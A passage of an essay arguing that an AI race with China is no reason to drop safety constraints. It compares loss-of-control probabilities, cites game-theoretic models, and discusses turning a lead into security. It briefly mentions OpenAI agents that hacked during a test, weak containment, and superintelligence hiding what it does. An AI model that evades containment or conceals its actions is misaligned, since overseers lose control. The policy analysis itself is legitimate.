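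Neither case was a loss of control in the relevant sense, because OpenAI could still contain its agents, pause their training and withhold a model. The July agents were also taking a test that asked them to hack, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work. Today's systems may also be a poor guide to superintelligence, which could be easier to control if developers learn from such failures, or harder if it is better at hiding what it is doing. Nobody can derive a figure such as 0.90 or 0.70 from two incidents.

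A safety constraint worked with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI tested and did not release after finding a problem. A developer that had dropped the test could have released the same model unaware of the problem. Supporters of racing can argue that dropping constraints might lose little because OpenAI's constraints failed in July, which is a fair point about weak containment. But in the example, dropping constraints helps only if the chance of keeping control stays above 0.74, and tests are the main way to find out whether it does. A government that dropped the tests would give up much of the evidence it needed to justify its decision.

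Constraints may also achieve less than their designers hope. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states then deploy powerful versions that they would otherwise have held back. In one example, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Just above that threshold, the state that is behind waits, and the overall risk drops. If American developers treated better containment as permission to train much more dangerous systems, the chance of keeping control might be well below 0.90. Supporters of racing could fairly argue from this that the gap between 0.90 and 0.70 is too wide, but it is a better argument for controlling how developers use containment than for removing it.

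The situation that supporters of racing describe also gives a more general reason to expect trouble with control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and ask what follows. If AI improved gradually, nobody would gain a decisive advantage because other countries could keep up. The claim therefore requires very fast progress, which leaves developers little time to work out how to control each new system. The system would also have to be able to defeat the armed forces of a great power, so losing control of it would be catastrophic for the country that built it.

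This argument would not apply if the advantage came slowly, as AI spread through the economy and the armed forces. But then a few weeks or months would seldom decide the outcome, so there would be much less reason to drop constraints to save that time.

### Turning a lead into security

Even if America is first to build a system it controls, it still has to decide what to do with its lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would have it do. Suppose America builds human-level AI a year or two before China. The Chinese government sees that it is possible, declares an emergency and races to build its own, perhaps with stolen American work. America could try to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking it, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, share the technology to placate China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth.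 Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic plans when the time came, and thinks they would choose an easier stopgap.

Gwern cites the atomic bomb as an example of a lead that the United States did not turn into lasting security. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on Moscow before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Gwern writes that this could in principle have preserved American supremacy, but that it was never going to happen. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

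Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence, unlike atomic bombs, could find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons without a massacre. That would improve the odds, but a president would still have to order an attack on a nuclear power while the lead lasted, relying on a new system untested in war. If even one submarine escaped, the order could kill millions of people. A chance of 0.50 for this step is not obviously too low.

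Katzke and Futerman add that China might attack an American AI project before it was finished, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think a threatened rival might do this. America could avoid an attack in only three ways. China might not realise how important the technology was, but then America would have no rival to race. America might keep its project secret, which would be hard with such enormous buildings and power supplies. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage raises a similar problem, because if China can steal American work it keeps up, and if it can't it has more reason to attack.

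This argument assumes that governments see the danger clearly and put survival first. Real governments often hesitate, and a Chinese leader might well prefer an uncertain future to a war with the United States. In the early nuclear years, America had the bomb first and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. If states rarely attack to stop a rival from getting a terrible weapon, America is less likely to suffer a first strike. But it is also less likely to stop China from catching up, which is a problem for a plan that depends on using a lead decisively.

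Katzke and Futerman also ask whether a victorious America would stay free. A company, an official or part of the security services that controlled such a system would have the same advantage over Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Racing would make this worse, because it rewards secrecy and leaves little time to set up checks on the people in charge. They may overstate how hard those checks would be to build. But if the aim is to save people from permanent dictatorship, an American dictatorship would not count as success either, even if it held off China.

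### If China is more careless

Supporters of racing argue that slowing down may not prevent a loss of control. If America slows down and a more careless China wins, people may lose control of a Chinese system instead.

Suppose, in the example, that China is certain to lose control if it gets there first. With constraints, the chance that either country loses control is 37 per cent (7 from America and 30 from China). Without them, it is 40.5 per cent (25.5 from America and 15 from China), so on these figures dropping constraints still makes a loss of control more likely. If China has an even chance of keeping control, the totals are 22 per cent with constraints and 33 without. The reply succeeds if constraints reduce America's chance of being first by much more. If they lowered that chance to 40 per cent and China were certain to lose control, the total with constraints would be 64 per cent,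 and dropping them would be safer.

Gan tests the idea in more detail. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe if the follower races at full speed with weaker safety research. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other. The last column assumes that the follower carries on after the leader has finished.

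| Leader's policy | Winner ends the rival's danger | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limit capability research to 5% of computing power and give safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Slow down to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

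The model supports the careless-rival argument against one kind of constraint, a ceiling on monthly risk. Considered alone, the ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65. But it slows the leader down late, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower nearly catch up. A pause at the start works much better if the leader uses it for safety research. A careless rival is therefore a reason to choose constraints carefully, and most constraints in this model still lead to better results than racing.

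The last column shows how much the outcome depends on whether the winner can use its lead to stop its rival. If it cannot, racing almost certainly leads to catastrophe, and a pause helps only a little. The leader does much better if the follower becomes more careful. The chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause falls from 94 per cent to 62 per cent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 per cent if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

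These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan, the paper's author, takes the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgment and treats it as the top of a range. With 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, a race between the two countries carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ranking of the policies is more useful than the figures, though it also depends on the assumption that early safety research keeps protecting people from later systems.

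### Racing now and being careful later

A more promising reply is that America could drop constraints now, get further ahead, and use the extra time for safety when the most dangerous systems arrive. It would also have longer to turn its lead into security. In the example, the chance of doing so would have to rise only from 0.50 to about 0.53 for dropping constraints to be the better option. If safety work late in the race instead raised the chance of keeping control from 0.70 to 0.80, the overall chance of success would be 34 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent with constraints.

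Such small improvements are not implausible. Later AI systems might also do much of the safety research, so a month of work then could achieve more than a month now. And a leader can have good reasons to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the companies hold back in equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up.

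Dropping a constraint saves at most the time the constraint takes. If that time is six weeks and America later spends six weeks on safety, it gains no lead and has run its systems without protection in the meantime. If it keeps the six-week lead instead, it has done nothing extra for safety. Six more weeks would also do little to answer Gwern, who doubts that a winner could use even a year decisively.

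The time may also be more useful at the start. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger from every later system to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Work done at the end comes too late for most of those systems. But about three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed race comes in the last three of its 18 months, which is a reason to save some time for the end. The model does not test a race followed by a full stop near the finish, so it does not rule out this plan. It also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive early and late, which the plan's supporters deny.

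Armstrong and colleagues give the idea some support, because a bigger lead makes the leader more careful in their model. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one who is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.4. But *Δ* measures the lead before any team skimps on safety, so a team cannot increase it by skimping. The result therefore supports better research and better protection against theft, which increase the lead without adding to the danger.

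### A poor chance and no chance

In the original example, America has a better chance of security if it keeps its constraints, so the last reply, that a poor chance is better than none, does not apply. It would be a good reply if America had no chance of security with the constraints in place. Suppose the constraints slowed America so much that its chance of being first fell to 5 per cent. Success would then be about 2 per cent likely with constraints and 30 per cent likely without them. America would have a real choice, but it would still have to justify raising the chance of losing control of its own system from 0.5 per cent to 25.5 per cent.

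Even critics of racing accept that it can make sense for a country facing bad enough odds. Katzke and Futerman imagine that America has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If America holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it and people either lose control or live under Chinese military dominance. If American leaders think these outcomes are equally bad, they will go ahead, and their reasoning is sound given those numbers.

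But that case compares building superintelligence with not building it, and a country could also build it while keeping its constraints. Suppose that keeping them would reduce the chance of losing control to 4 per cent and leave a 3 per cent chance that China built it first. The total danger would be 7 per cent, less than the 10 per cent from building it without constraints. The country would then have good reason to join the race but no reason to drop its constraints.

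The conclusion also depends on treating domination as no better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race with an atomic test. Primoratz also considers extermination worse than enslavement. If domination is half as bad as extinction, the 20 per cent chance of domination is only as bad as the 10 per cent chance of extinction. If it is a third as bad, America should hold back.

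Officials in a race may not make these distinctions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.
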